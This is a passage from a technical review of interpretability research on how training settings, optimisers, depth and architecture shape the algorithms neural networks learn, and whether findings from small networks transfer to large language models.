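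The theory also places the window too early. Ali estimates that the rule would be half-learned after about 640 steps at the smallest scale, which implies about 250 steps at the scale used for the table. According to the theorem, decay that begins after this point should change nothing, yet windows that began between steps 2,500 and 12,500 worked best. The estimate assumes that the network keeps learning the rule at the initial rate, whereas two weights that multiply each other grow faster as they get larger.

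The effect of when weight decay is applied depends on the task. In modular addition, Ali found that networks generalised after about 700 steps with constant decay and about 3,500 when decay was limited to part of training. This fits Pracher and colleagues' account, in which progress accumulates with every step of decay.

### Optimisers

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed. A network's loss has many minima, and optimisers that take different paths can end at different ones. The choice of optimiser therefore limits which functions a network can learn in practice, even if its architecture could represent others.

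Pascanu and colleagues' main example compares Shampoo with SGD (plain gradient steps) and AdamW. Shampoo accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others, which they expect to prevent wasted movement and produce more compact representations. They trained small networks on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in sequence, each with the pixels rearranged differently. Over ten seeds with matched initial weights, the Shampoo networks forgot less of the earlier versions, and their internal signals occupied fewer dimensions. In a second test, networks learned the digits two at a time. Those trained with Adam did well only on the last pair, while those trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

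These experiments show that the optimiser can change a network's representations as well as its accuracy, but they don't identify the algorithms the networks learn. Pascanu and colleagues also propose an optimiser that favours sparse weights by taking smaller steps for weights near zero.

They answer two objections. The first is that rewriting the model's parameters could achieve the same effect as changing the optimiser. They accept this but argue that the optimiser is sometimes easier to change, especially when fine-tuning a large model whose architecture is fixed. The second is that networks should learn what they need from data, without biases built in by hand. They reply that every training method has biases, so it is better to choose them deliberately.

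Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, give a clearer case of two solutions that fit equally well. Muon is a newer optimiser that makes each update equally strong in all the directions it affects. In a simple linear network, gradient descent takes time proportional to $1/s$ to learn a feature of strength $s$, so it learns strong features first. A simplified version of Muon learns all features at the same speed and takes time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$ to finish learning one of strength $s$, so it finishes weak features first.

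They tested the consequences on a network with seven input formats and seven output formats, joined by a shared middle layer. The task was the same for every combination of formats, but training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. Both SGD and simplified Muon fitted the training data perfectly. The network trained with SGD also handled the unseen combinations, and its middle layer used about four dimensions, as many as the task needs. The network trained with simplified Muon failed on unseen combinations and used many more dimensions, which suggests that it had memorised each combination separately. These descriptions of what the networks learned are based on their behaviour with unseen combinations and the structure of their weights, which is better evidence than accuracy alone.

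Learning strong features first isn't always an advantage. Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to images of digits, whose position gave away the answer. SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did when the pixel was faint, but when it was bright, SGD relied on the pixel and Muon did better on images without it. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) also found mixed results. Muon beat Adam on 3D shapes with all three architectures tested, but did worse on one molecular dataset.

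The effect of initialisation can depend on an optimiser's settings as well as on which optimiser is used. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from initial weights of many scales. With SGD at a low learning rate, all of them fitted the training data, but average test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points with the initial scale. Training for 5,000 passes didn't narrow the gap. With Adam, AdamW and Muon, the variation was 4 to 5 points. Well-tuned SGD, with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and augmented data, removed the variation.

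Das and colleagues attribute this to the amount of regularisation that accumulates during training. For weight decay, they measure that amount as $\lambda$ times the sum of the learning rates over all steps, the same quantity that sets the time to generalise in Pracher and colleagues' theory. Their evidence is accuracy and weight norms, so it shows that initialisation stopped affecting performance but can't show whether the networks learned the same algorithm.

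Comparing optimisers after a fixed number of steps can also mistake a difference in training speed for a difference in the kind of solution learned. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead compared networks at equal training loss. Most of the effect of the learning rate disappeared, but the strength of Adam-style rescaling still changed how updates were spread over the weights. Researchers mapping algorithms across optimisers should therefore tune each optimiser separately and compare networks at the same loss before attributing a difference in algorithm to the optimiser.

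## Varying depth and the type of architecture

Depth limits how many steps a network can carry out in one pass, because each layer can only use what earlier layers produced. The type of architecture determines what a single layer can do. In modular addition, most of the deeper networks matched neither the Clock nor the Pizza algorithm, so the clearest results about depth come from other tasks.

### Regression at different depths

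*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) gives an early map of which algorithms transformers learn at different depths. It uses in-context linear regression, the task Raventós and colleagues later used to study data diversity. It compares a transformer's predictions with those of three textbook methods for estimating the hidden weights $w$ from example inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$.

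Least squares picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Ridge regression also penalises large weights, with strength $\lambda$. Gradient descent starts from $w = 0$ and improves the estimate in steps of size $\alpha$:

$$w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y, \qquad w \leftarrow w + 2\alpha \sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)\,x_i$$

The rows of $X$ are the example inputs. Ridge regression approaches least squares as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. Suppose the rule is $y = 2x$ and the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). Least squares gives $w = 2$, ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ gives 1.67, and one gradient step with $\alpha = 0.05$ gives 1. For a new input of 3, the predictions are 6, 5 and 3.

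One-layer transformers came closest to a single gradient step, although the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. When the networks were wide and deep enough, their predictions converged to those of the best possible estimator, which depends on the noise in the examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that ridge regression gives the average of all plausible weights when the weights and the noise follow a normal distribution.

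These labels come from comparing outputs, and the three methods are closely related. In the example above, a second gradient step gives 1.5, a third gives 1.75, and further steps approach the least-squares answer. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1.67$ also gives 1.5. With several unknown weights, gradient descent and ridge regression match only approximately, but if deeper transformers simply ran more gradient steps, they might pass through all three regions as depth increased without changing their algorithm.

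Some later work suggests the same. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reviews studies of regression and concludes that transformers mostly solve it by forms of gradient descent. One layer of linear attention can carry out one step of gradient descent, and a stack of layers can improve on the plain method by correcting for curvature. Much of this evidence comes from hand-built networks, which show what a transformer could do rather than what it learns. Akyürek and colleagues also proved that a transformer can compute ridge regression directly, so outputs alone don't show which algorithm it uses.

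### Following a sequence of swaps

Depth limits a network more when it has to track something that keeps changing. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to give the objects' current order.

Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC, and we swap the cups in places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The order becomes BAC, BCA, ACB and finally CAB. A model that processed one swap per layer would need about 100 layers for 100 swaps, far more than these models have.

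The associative algorithm combines neighbouring moves first. Moves 1 and 2 together turn ABC into BCA, which shifts every cup one place to the left and sends the first cup to the end. Moves 3 and 4 together have the same effect. The next layer combines the two shifts, which gives CAB. In general, if $a_t$ is the move at position $t$ and $h_{t,\ell}$ is what layer $\ell$ stores there, then

$$h_{t,\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\; h_{t,\,\ell-1} = a_{t-2^{\ell}+1} \cdots a_t$$

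Each layer doubles the number of moves covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves.

The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether a rearrangement is even or odd, meaning whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. Four swaps make an even rearrangement, so the final order must be ABC, BCA or CAB. A network can work out parity in a fixed number of layers by counting the odd moves. It then finds the rest of the answer by combining neighbouring moves. For example, it might narrow the order down to CAB or ACB, and the parity then picks CAB. Li and colleagues found this structure in the models' internal signals for three objects, which formed three clusters, each with one even and one odd order, although the pairings differed between models.

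They sorted the models with the patching and classifier tests described earlier, which always agreed. In parity-associative models trained on three objects, the classifier gave the correct order a probability of about one third by around the second layer, which is what parity information alone would allow. These models also had early attention heads that focused on odd moves. The clearest such head attended significantly more to odd moves than to even ones at 90% of sequence lengths, compared with 3% for the highest-scoring head in an associative model.

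Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step tracking. They also found no model that solved the three-object task entirely in a fixed number of layers, although such a solution exists. They caution that a model could pass their tests and still use a more complicated mechanism than either algorithm.

### Which algorithm a model learns

Changing only the order of the training data switched a model from one algorithm to the other. Model size had little effect, but model family and earlier training mattered a lot.

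| Training before the permutation task | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| None | Roughly even split | Mostly parity-associative |
| Ordinary language pretraining | Roughly even split | Mostly associative |
| Artificial documents with topics | Associative | Associative |
| Predicting parity | Parity-associative | Parity-associative |
| Language pretraining, then predicting parity | Not reported | Parity-associative |

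To label this many runs, Li and colleagues used a quicker readout after 10,000 training steps. Associative and parity-associative models both answered almost perfectly up to about the training length and then failed abruptly. In parity-associative models, the parity of the answer stayed correct on longer sequences than the answer itself did, while in associative models the parity and the answer failed at the same length. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences, and they also tended to learn faster and reach a lower loss.

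The last three rows of the table show that developers can steer a model towards either algorithm. Practice at predicting parity teaches the shortcut directly. It worked even on pretrained Pythia models, which would otherwise have learned the associative algorithm. The artificial documents used the six rearrangements of three objects as their words, with different words common in different topics. They contained no answers to the permutation task, and it is unclear why they favour the associative algorithm. Documents with random words had no effect, so the steering depends on the statistics of the text and not just on extra training.

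Li and colleagues also tried, unsuccessfully, to control which algorithm a model learns by starting training on short sequences, where they expected parity to be less useful. They trained five GPT-2 models on sequences of 10 moves, then 25, 50 and 100. Two learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one. All five handled 25 moves equally well and diverged only when training moved on to 50.

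Neither algorithm lets a network of fixed depth follow arbitrarily many moves. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) explains that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for five objects in a single pass. Writing out intermediate steps avoids the limit in principle but doesn't guarantee success. When ten language models reasoned through five documents of 1,000 swaps each, three models got all five documents right and five models got at most one right.

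### How different architectures recall a pair

Recurrent networks also avoid the depth limit, because they read one token at a time and update a fixed-size state. A longer sequence therefore gives them more steps without more layers. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) rewrote permutation tracking as code that sometimes prints the current state. Suitable recurrent networks did well on this task, but transformers failed.

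Not every recurrent design has this advantage. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) describes networks trained on sequences of 4 to 18 rearrangements of five objects and tested on sequences of up to 180. Mamba, a popular recurrent design, did only slightly better than GPT-2, but a design with a built-in scan made very few errors. Both comparisons measure only accuracy.

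Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, compared the internals of seven architectures on associative recall. The context lists pairs of keys and values, such as A 2 C 3 F 9, and ends with a query, such as C. The correct answer is 3. A transformer can look back at every earlier token. A state space model, the family that includes Mamba, has to compress them into its state $Z$:

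$$Z_i = A_i Z_{i-1} + B_i X_i, \qquad Y_i = C_i Z_i + D_i X_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the input at position $i$ and $Y_i$ is the output. The matrices control what the model keeps, writes and reads.

After training two-layer networks on 32 pairs, Arora and colleagues replaced the relevant key with another, so that the networks could no longer answer. They then restored the original signal between the two layers, one position at a time. If restoring it at the value brings back the correct answer, the first layer must have stored the key alongside its value, as happens in an induction circuit. If restoring it at the query brings back the correct answer, the first layer has passed the information to the last position. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for networks of width 256.

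| Architecture | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 99% | 7% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| DeltaNet | 85% | 1% | 1% | 85% |
| Hyena | 30% | 2% | 2% | 30% |

The Based architecture combines a simplified form of attention with short convolutions, which mix each token with the few tokens before it using fixed weights. Like the transformer, it stores each pair through induction. The other three architectures, Mamba, H3 and BaseConv, seem to form the association only at the last position, which Arora and colleagues call direct retrieval. Results from one-layer networks support this interpretation, since Mamba reached 96% accuracy while the transformer and Based failed. H3 and BaseConv did poorly even with two layers.

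However, the test compares signals between layers and can't show what happens within one. Mamba's layers also begin with a short convolution, so Arora and colleagues repeated the intervention on its output. In nine of the ten Mamba networks that had learned the task, the convolution had moved the key's information to the *next key*. In A 2 C 3, the position of C would then hold information about A. They count this as induction because the network first links a key to its value and retrieves the value later. Mamba has no attention heads, so this isn't an induction head, but the strategy is the same as the transformer's.

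The pairs in this task are always neighbours, which suits a short convolution. Arora and colleagues therefore designed Associative Treecall, in which a random grammar generates the text and related symbols can be far apart. A similar problem in English is working out who ate the chicken in "John had chicken and Mary had pork". On this new task, most architectures used the same mechanism as before, but Mamba now had the best results overall.

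Without its convolution, Mamba failed to learn ordinary recall but still reached 93% on Treecall at width 256. Restoring the signal at the value now recovered the answer, so Mamba had switched to two-layer induction like a transformer's. A label such as "direct retrieval" therefore applies to an architecture only on a particular task.

Induction was not clearly the more general solution. When Arora and colleagues withheld some query–answer combinations from training, the transformer's accuracy was 96% on familiar combinations and 68% on new ones. The transformer and Mamba used different mechanisms, but both generalised better than most of the other architectures.

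### When the axis is a list

Researchers can vary depth or attention rate in steps and look for the point where the learned algorithm changes. They can't do this between a transformer and Mamba, and the two differ in many ways at once. Even GPT-2 and Pythia, which are both transformers, differ in how they encode position, whether attention and the MLP run in parallel, and whether the input and output embeddings share weights. Any of these differences could explain why the two models learn different state-tracking algorithms.

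One remedy is to turn a difference between architectures into a setting that can be varied. Zhong and colleagues did this with the attention rate, and Arora and colleagues with the length of Mamba's convolution. Mamba failed at ordinary recall when the convolution covered only the current token and succeeded once it also covered the preceding one. The boundary falls there because the value comes right after its key.

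The effect of a badly chosen learning rate can be mistaken for a difference in mechanism. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, trained over 3,000 networks on a version of recall with several queries per sequence. Transformers succeeded over a wide range of learning rates, but Mamba and Hyena succeeded only in a narrow range that an earlier, coarser search could miss. With careful tuning, a one-layer Mamba scored 99%, and 98% without its convolution. This contradicts Arora and colleagues' finding that Mamba needs the convolution for ordinary recall. Tuning may not fully explain the disagreement, because Arora and colleagues also searched over learning rates, and their networks had only one query per sequence to learn from.

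*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) tested the convolution more directly by changing one feature at a time while keeping the size of the recurrent state fixed. One type of network used a delta rule, which erases the old value stored under a key before writing a new one. The other was a version of Mamba-2, which can only let stored information fade. The table gives accuracy with 32 pairs.

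| Network | Learning rate | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta rule | Same for both | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Delta rule | Tuned separately | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Mamba-2 type | Same for both | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Mamba-2 type | Tuned without convolution only | 0.17 | Not retuned |

Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right. Tuning removed most of the convolution's apparent benefit for the delta rule but made almost no difference for the Mamba-2 type. Boesch and Wee also point out that many studies compared Mamba, which has a convolution, with recurrent networks that lack one. Those studies were largely measuring the effect of the convolution.

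Another of their experiments shows that an architecture can fail to learn a task it is able to solve. The networks had to remember just four pairs while reading distracting tokens. All 45 runs with recurrent networks stayed at chance, and all 15 with transformers were perfect. But when Boesch and Wee varied the distance between the pairs and the query during training, 7 of 10 runs with an unchanged recurrent network succeeded. The architecture could represent the solution, but the original training rarely found it. A map based only on the original runs would wrongly suggest that recurrent networks can't do the task.

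Matching networks by size doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained networks with 150 million weights to copy a sequence. A 12-layer transformer and a Mamba with 12 wider layers both got perfect scores, but a 24-layer Mamba scored 16%. Matching by depth can instead put transformers at a disadvantage, since an ordinary induction circuit needs two attention layers.

A list of architectures can still have some order. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (Cooper, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that mix attention layers (T) with state space layers (S). In one task, the network has to look back a fixed distance from each of several markers and remember the latest relevant token until the end. The order TS suits this task better than ST because an attention layer with a limited window can look back, and a later state space layer can carry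 the token forward.

They then trained all 16 possible four-layer networks, with the same memory budget for each. The 11 that had a T somewhere before an S were perfect with every seed. The other five never were, and their best scores ranged from 0.13 for SSSS to 0.87 for TTTT. The boundary on this map therefore depends on which layers an architecture has and in what order, rather than on a numerical value. In theory, an extra layer can pass its input along, so a longer network can do whatever a shorter one inside it, such as TS, can do.

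The rule doesn't always predict the result of training. On a task that calls for TST, the five-layer network STSTS did worse than the other networks containing that order. The best order also depends on the task. Cooper and colleagues prove that every arrangement of layers has some task on which it needs fewer resources than any other arrangement of the same depth.

They also trained eight-layer networks on recall and used linear classifiers to find where the answer became readable. The largest gain came at the first attention layer. When a network started with two attention layers, the state space layers after them added more, but when it started with three, the state space layers added little. The classifiers show where the answer is available, but not which layers the network relies on. Restoring signals between layers, as Arora and colleagues did, could show whether the extra attention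 layer changes the algorithm.

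## Testing whether a map predicts larger models

Researchers can train a small network hundreds of times with different settings, but they usually have only one training run of a large language model. Whether a map of small networks is useful for a large model depends on which of three claims is true.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Larger models use the same algorithms | Interventions that find the algorithm in models of several sizes |
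| Boundary rule | The boundary moves with size in a known way | A formula, fitted to small networks, that predicts the boundary in larger ones left out of the fit |
| Advance prediction | A map drawn beforehand names the algorithm a new large model will learn | A forecast published before training that beats always guessing the commonest algorithm |

Finding the same two algorithms at every model size doesn't guarantee a rule for where the boundary between them falls, because that boundary could move erratically as size changes. Predicting which algorithm a new model will learn is harder still, because the new model usually differs from the mapped networks in more than size.

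### Induction heads and Markov chains

The best evidence for recurrence comes from induction heads. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which parts of two models can correspond. They can do the same job, appear at a similar point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to the same kinds of parts, or occupy the same region of weight space. According to Trott, earlier studies show that induction heads in models of various sizes correspond in the first four ways. Trott gives no evidence for the fifth.

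Trott also tested a simpler component, attention heads that attend to the preceding token, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps (about 2 billion tokens) in all four sizes, though somewhat earlier in larger models. Their depth in the network varied considerably. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the results show that the attention pattern recurs but not that every model uses it in the same way.

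Park and colleagues tested the existing 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 models on their Markov-chain task. They wrote sequences from a ten-symbol chain as digits separated by commas and compared the models' predictions with the true transition probabilities. With a plain prompt, the models' error was between that of the unigram generalising predictor and that of the bigram one, and larger models had lower error. Telling the 70-billion-parameter model that the sequence came from a Markov process reduced its error substantially.

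If a model's error falls between the errors of two predictors, that doesn't identify its algorithm. The model could be mixing the two predictors or counting pairs inaccurately. Park and colleagues didn't examine the circuits, but suggest doing so in future work. Their test also can't show the boundary between memorising and generalising, because nobody had trained Llama on a fixed set of chains that it could recall.

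### How language models add numbers

Addition allows a closer comparison with small networks. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a disagreement about how language models add. Some researchers argue that the models run an algorithm on circular representations of numbers, while others argue that they combine many rules of thumb.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that three language models represent numbers as a helix, which combines circles of several periods with a straight line. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum $a+b$ fitted the internal signals better than 27 principal components did. The paper concludes that the models use the Clock algorithm, whose central step is producing the sum's helix. However, the Pizza algorithm also produces the angle of the sum, so this evidence shows that the models add on circles but doesn't establish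 which of the two algorithms they use.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) cites evidence for the opposing view from Nikankin and co-authors, who found a "bag of heuristics" spread over sets of neurons instead of a general algorithm. One heuristic responds when the two numbers in an arithmetic problem are equal. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared these neurons on problems written as symbols, words and code. The neurons mostly kept the same heuristic across the three forms, and the pattern was similar in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

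The most detailed study of the neurons shows that the two accounts are compatible. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and later converts 14 to February. Because the model represents months on a circle, work on small networks suggests that it would add modulo 12 instead.

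Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying the model's internal signal for a sum from one prompt into another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from the August question into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The signal also differed between 9 and 21, although both correspond to September.

The model relies mostly on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, for this computation. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period. One neuron responds to odd sums and another to even ones, and removing both shifted probability towards neighbouring answers. Each of the 28 neurons follows something like a rule of thumb, but together the neurons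 in a group indicate the sum's position on a circle.

The way the neurons combine the numbers also exposes a gap in the small-network map. Llama's MLP layers are gated, which means they multiply two signals:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)W_{\text{down}}$$

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number through the gate and the other through the second signal. In Zhong and colleagues' networks, only attention could multiply the inputs directly. A gated layer can also multiply them directly, so the attention rate may have much less influence on which algorithm a gated model learns.

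Feucht and colleagues studied one model and warn that the mechanism may not generalise to others. The evidence about representations covers more models. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports similar geometry in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and a slightly different curvature in Gemma-3-4B. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues found that simple classifiers could read a number's remainder modulo 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

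Fu and colleagues also show why a periodic pattern alone is weak evidence. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, on the same text. The LSTM's number embeddings had a stronger period-10 pattern than the transformer's, yet a linear classifier couldn't recover the last digit from them because the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied too much. Even the frequencies of number tokens in the training text show the same periods.

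A model also doesn't necessarily have a general method for addition just because a classifier can read a remainder from it. In one version of Llama-3.2-1B, a classifier could read the last digit of the sum (its remainder when divided by 10) 12.7% of the time, and in another, 84.8%. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* reports that accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers in the second version.

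How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects what it learns, and the Clock and Pizza map has no axis for tokenisation. When Fu and colleagues trained models on addition from scratch, circular representations formed if numbers were several tokens long, because each output token then required a sum modulo 1,000. If each number was a single token, whether circular representations formed depended on the optimiser.

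### Does the boundary follow a rule?

Measuring a boundary at two network sizes reveals little about where it will lie at larger sizes. Park and colleagues found that quadrupling the width raised the number of chains needed from 64 to 1,024. If this threshold grows with the square of the width, a network of width 4,096 would need about 262,000 chains. If it grows linearly through the same two points, the network would need about 20,000.

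The two points are also imprecise, because Park and colleagues doubled the number of chains from one setting to the next. The threshold could lie anywhere between 32 and 64 chains for the narrower network and between 512 and 1,024 for the wider one. Even if the rule is a power law, its exponent could be between 1.5 and 2.5, which puts the forecast threshold for width 4,096 between about 33,000 and over a million chains. The threshold might also stop growing with width, since Raventós and colleagues found no effect of width in their larger network.

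A formula for when induction heads form comes closest to a scaling rule. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models with 50 to 350 million parameters and examined existing ones with up to 7 billion. They estimated the number of training updates before induction heads appear as

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

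where $B$ is the number of sequences per update and $C$ is the number of tokens per sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Model size had no significant effect, so they left it out. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986.

That correlation measures how well the formula fits the runs. Aoyama and colleagues refitted it for three seeds, but they don't report fitting it to small models and then testing it on larger ones. The formula also predicts when a component appears, whereas a boundary rule has to predict which algorithm the model ends up using. If learning speed sets the boundary, researchers would also need to know how the time to memorise changes with model size.

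Aoyama and colleagues fitted an actual boundary too, between training texts that produce induction heads and texts that don't. One axis, frequency, is how often a token recurs after an earlier appearance. The other, reliability, is how often the token that followed it then follows it again. The fitted line is

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

At a frequency of 10%, induction heads form only when reliability exceeds about 37%, and at a frequency of 1%, only when it exceeds about 89%. This boundary comes from 60 models that all had 50 million parameters, so it doesn't show whether the boundary changes with model size. None of the studies discussed here fits a rule for how a boundary changes with size and then tests it on sizes left out of the fit.

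### A phase diagram of trained and untrained models

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, drew a diagram that does cover real language models. Its axes are measurements of a model's internal vectors as it reads a document:

$$u = \frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,C^2}}, \qquad d_C = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,C)^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,C^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the average vector of this document minus the average vector of other documents, and $C$ is the covariance of the vectors within the document. Document distinguishability, $u$, is high when the document stands out from others. Document dimension, $d_C$, is the effective number of directions in which the document's vectors vary.

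Each layer gives one point, so a model's layers form a path across the diagram. The paths of eight trained models from five families ended in a central region called the working phase. Most paths from 156 untrained networks went outwards into the drifting phase. Nearly all of Pythia-1.4B's deeper layers moved into the working phase between training steps 256 and 512.

The diagram therefore separates trained networks from untrained ones but doesn't separate algorithms, since two trained models could use different algorithms and end up in the same place. Developers also can't use it to choose settings, because they can measure the quantities on its axes only once the network exists.

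### Conflicting evidence about circuits

If circuits changed unpredictably with size, it would be doubtful whether a small model's circuits even recur in larger ones. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the type of attention matters more than size. In multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values, the signals that determine where it attends and what it copies. In grouped-query attention, several heads share them. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention.

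One task was to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John then gives away a mango, the recipient must be Mary. The other tasks were copying from repeated random tokens and recalling facts. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove to cut a model's performance by 80%.

| Model | Heads sharing each set of values | Names | Copying | Facts known to the whole family |
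|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | No working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The Qwen circuits look far more concentrated than the Pythia circuits at every size, but the removals aren't equivalent because, as Venkatesh notes, removing a shared head disrupts every attention head that uses it. If each removal in Qwen disables six or seven heads, the names task takes six or seven heads in Qwen and two to five in Pythia. By that count, the difference on copying also largely disappears, and only the difference on facts remains large.

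In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts is in the first layer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) shows that removing first-layer heads can be destructive whichever ones are chosen. In one model, removing random first-layer heads cut accuracy on a sequence task by 57.5 points on average. Venkatesh's control removed a head from a middle layer, so it can't rule out that removing a first-layer head does general damage to how the model processes its input.

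Venkatesh also reports a sudden change in factual recall between the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models. The paper's text gives eight removals for the smaller model, but its results table gives one, the same as for the larger models. The two families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe. Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models, trained with and without shared heads, could isolate the effect of attention.

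Xu kept size roughly constant by comparing three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many expert MLPs. For each task, Xu selected heads by their attention pattern, removed them as a group and compared the loss in performance with that from removing ten random groups in the same layers. The table gives the most important group and how many percentage points accuracy fell when it was removed.

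| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right name | Preceding-token heads (82) | Heads attending to the repeated name (32) | Heads attending to the correct name (18) |
| Give a later year | Heads attending to the starting year (69) | No group lowered accuracy much | Preceding-token heads (6) |
| Continue a sequence | Heads selected for attending to the current item (38) | Heads attending to the current item (81) | Preceding-token heads (58) |
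| Recall who lives where | No clear main group | Preceding-token heads (32) | Preceding-token heads (38) |

OLMo and OLMoE depend on the same kind of head in the last task, with fairly similar effects, so Xu goes a little too far in concluding that no two of the twelve combinations share a main circuit with a comparable effect. But all three models differ on the names task. Each model comes from a single training run, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the seed, the data or the architecture causes the differences.

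Backup circuits can also change which group of heads appears most important. In Pythia, removing the heads that attend to the correct name slightly improved accuracy, while removing those that attend to the repeated name lowered it by 33 points. Removing both groups lowered it by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name. Two models could use the same algorithm but have different backups, and this test would then identify different main circuits in them.

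*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives another reason not to equate circuits with algorithms. It used tokens of different frequencies to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Within each model, the circuits differed in structure, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

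The tests correctly identified two distinct mechanisms in six small transformers trained to copy under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another. They could still miss very small effects, or differences at particular token positions. The study also compares circuits only within a single model, so it can't show that Xu's three models share a mechanism. For Xu's comparison, it implies that researchers should look for shared intermediate steps, at a stated level of description, before deciding that the algorithms differ.

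### How strong the case for transfer is

The best argument for transfer is that models of all sizes are trained on similar text to predict the next token. Induction heads and circular number representations appear in models of widely different sizes, and Aoyama and colleagues' timing formula works without a term for size. Researchers have also used findings from small networks to decide what to look for in larger ones. Feucht and colleagues searched for circles in Llama partly because networks trained on modular addition use them.

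The same study also provides the best argument against expecting the map to predict larger models. Llama had the expected ingredients but combined them into an algorithm that the small-network map doesn't contain. A network trained only on addition modulo 12 has to learn a circuit for it, whereas a language model that can already add can reuse its addition circuit for problems about months of the year. A map of one task in isolation can't predict this reuse, even with a perfect rule for its boundaries.

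There is therefore good evidence that some components and representations recur, but weaker evidence that complete algorithms do. It is still unclear whether a boundary rule holds, and the months example is evidence against using isolated tasks to make predictions in advance.

### A test with a forecast made in advance

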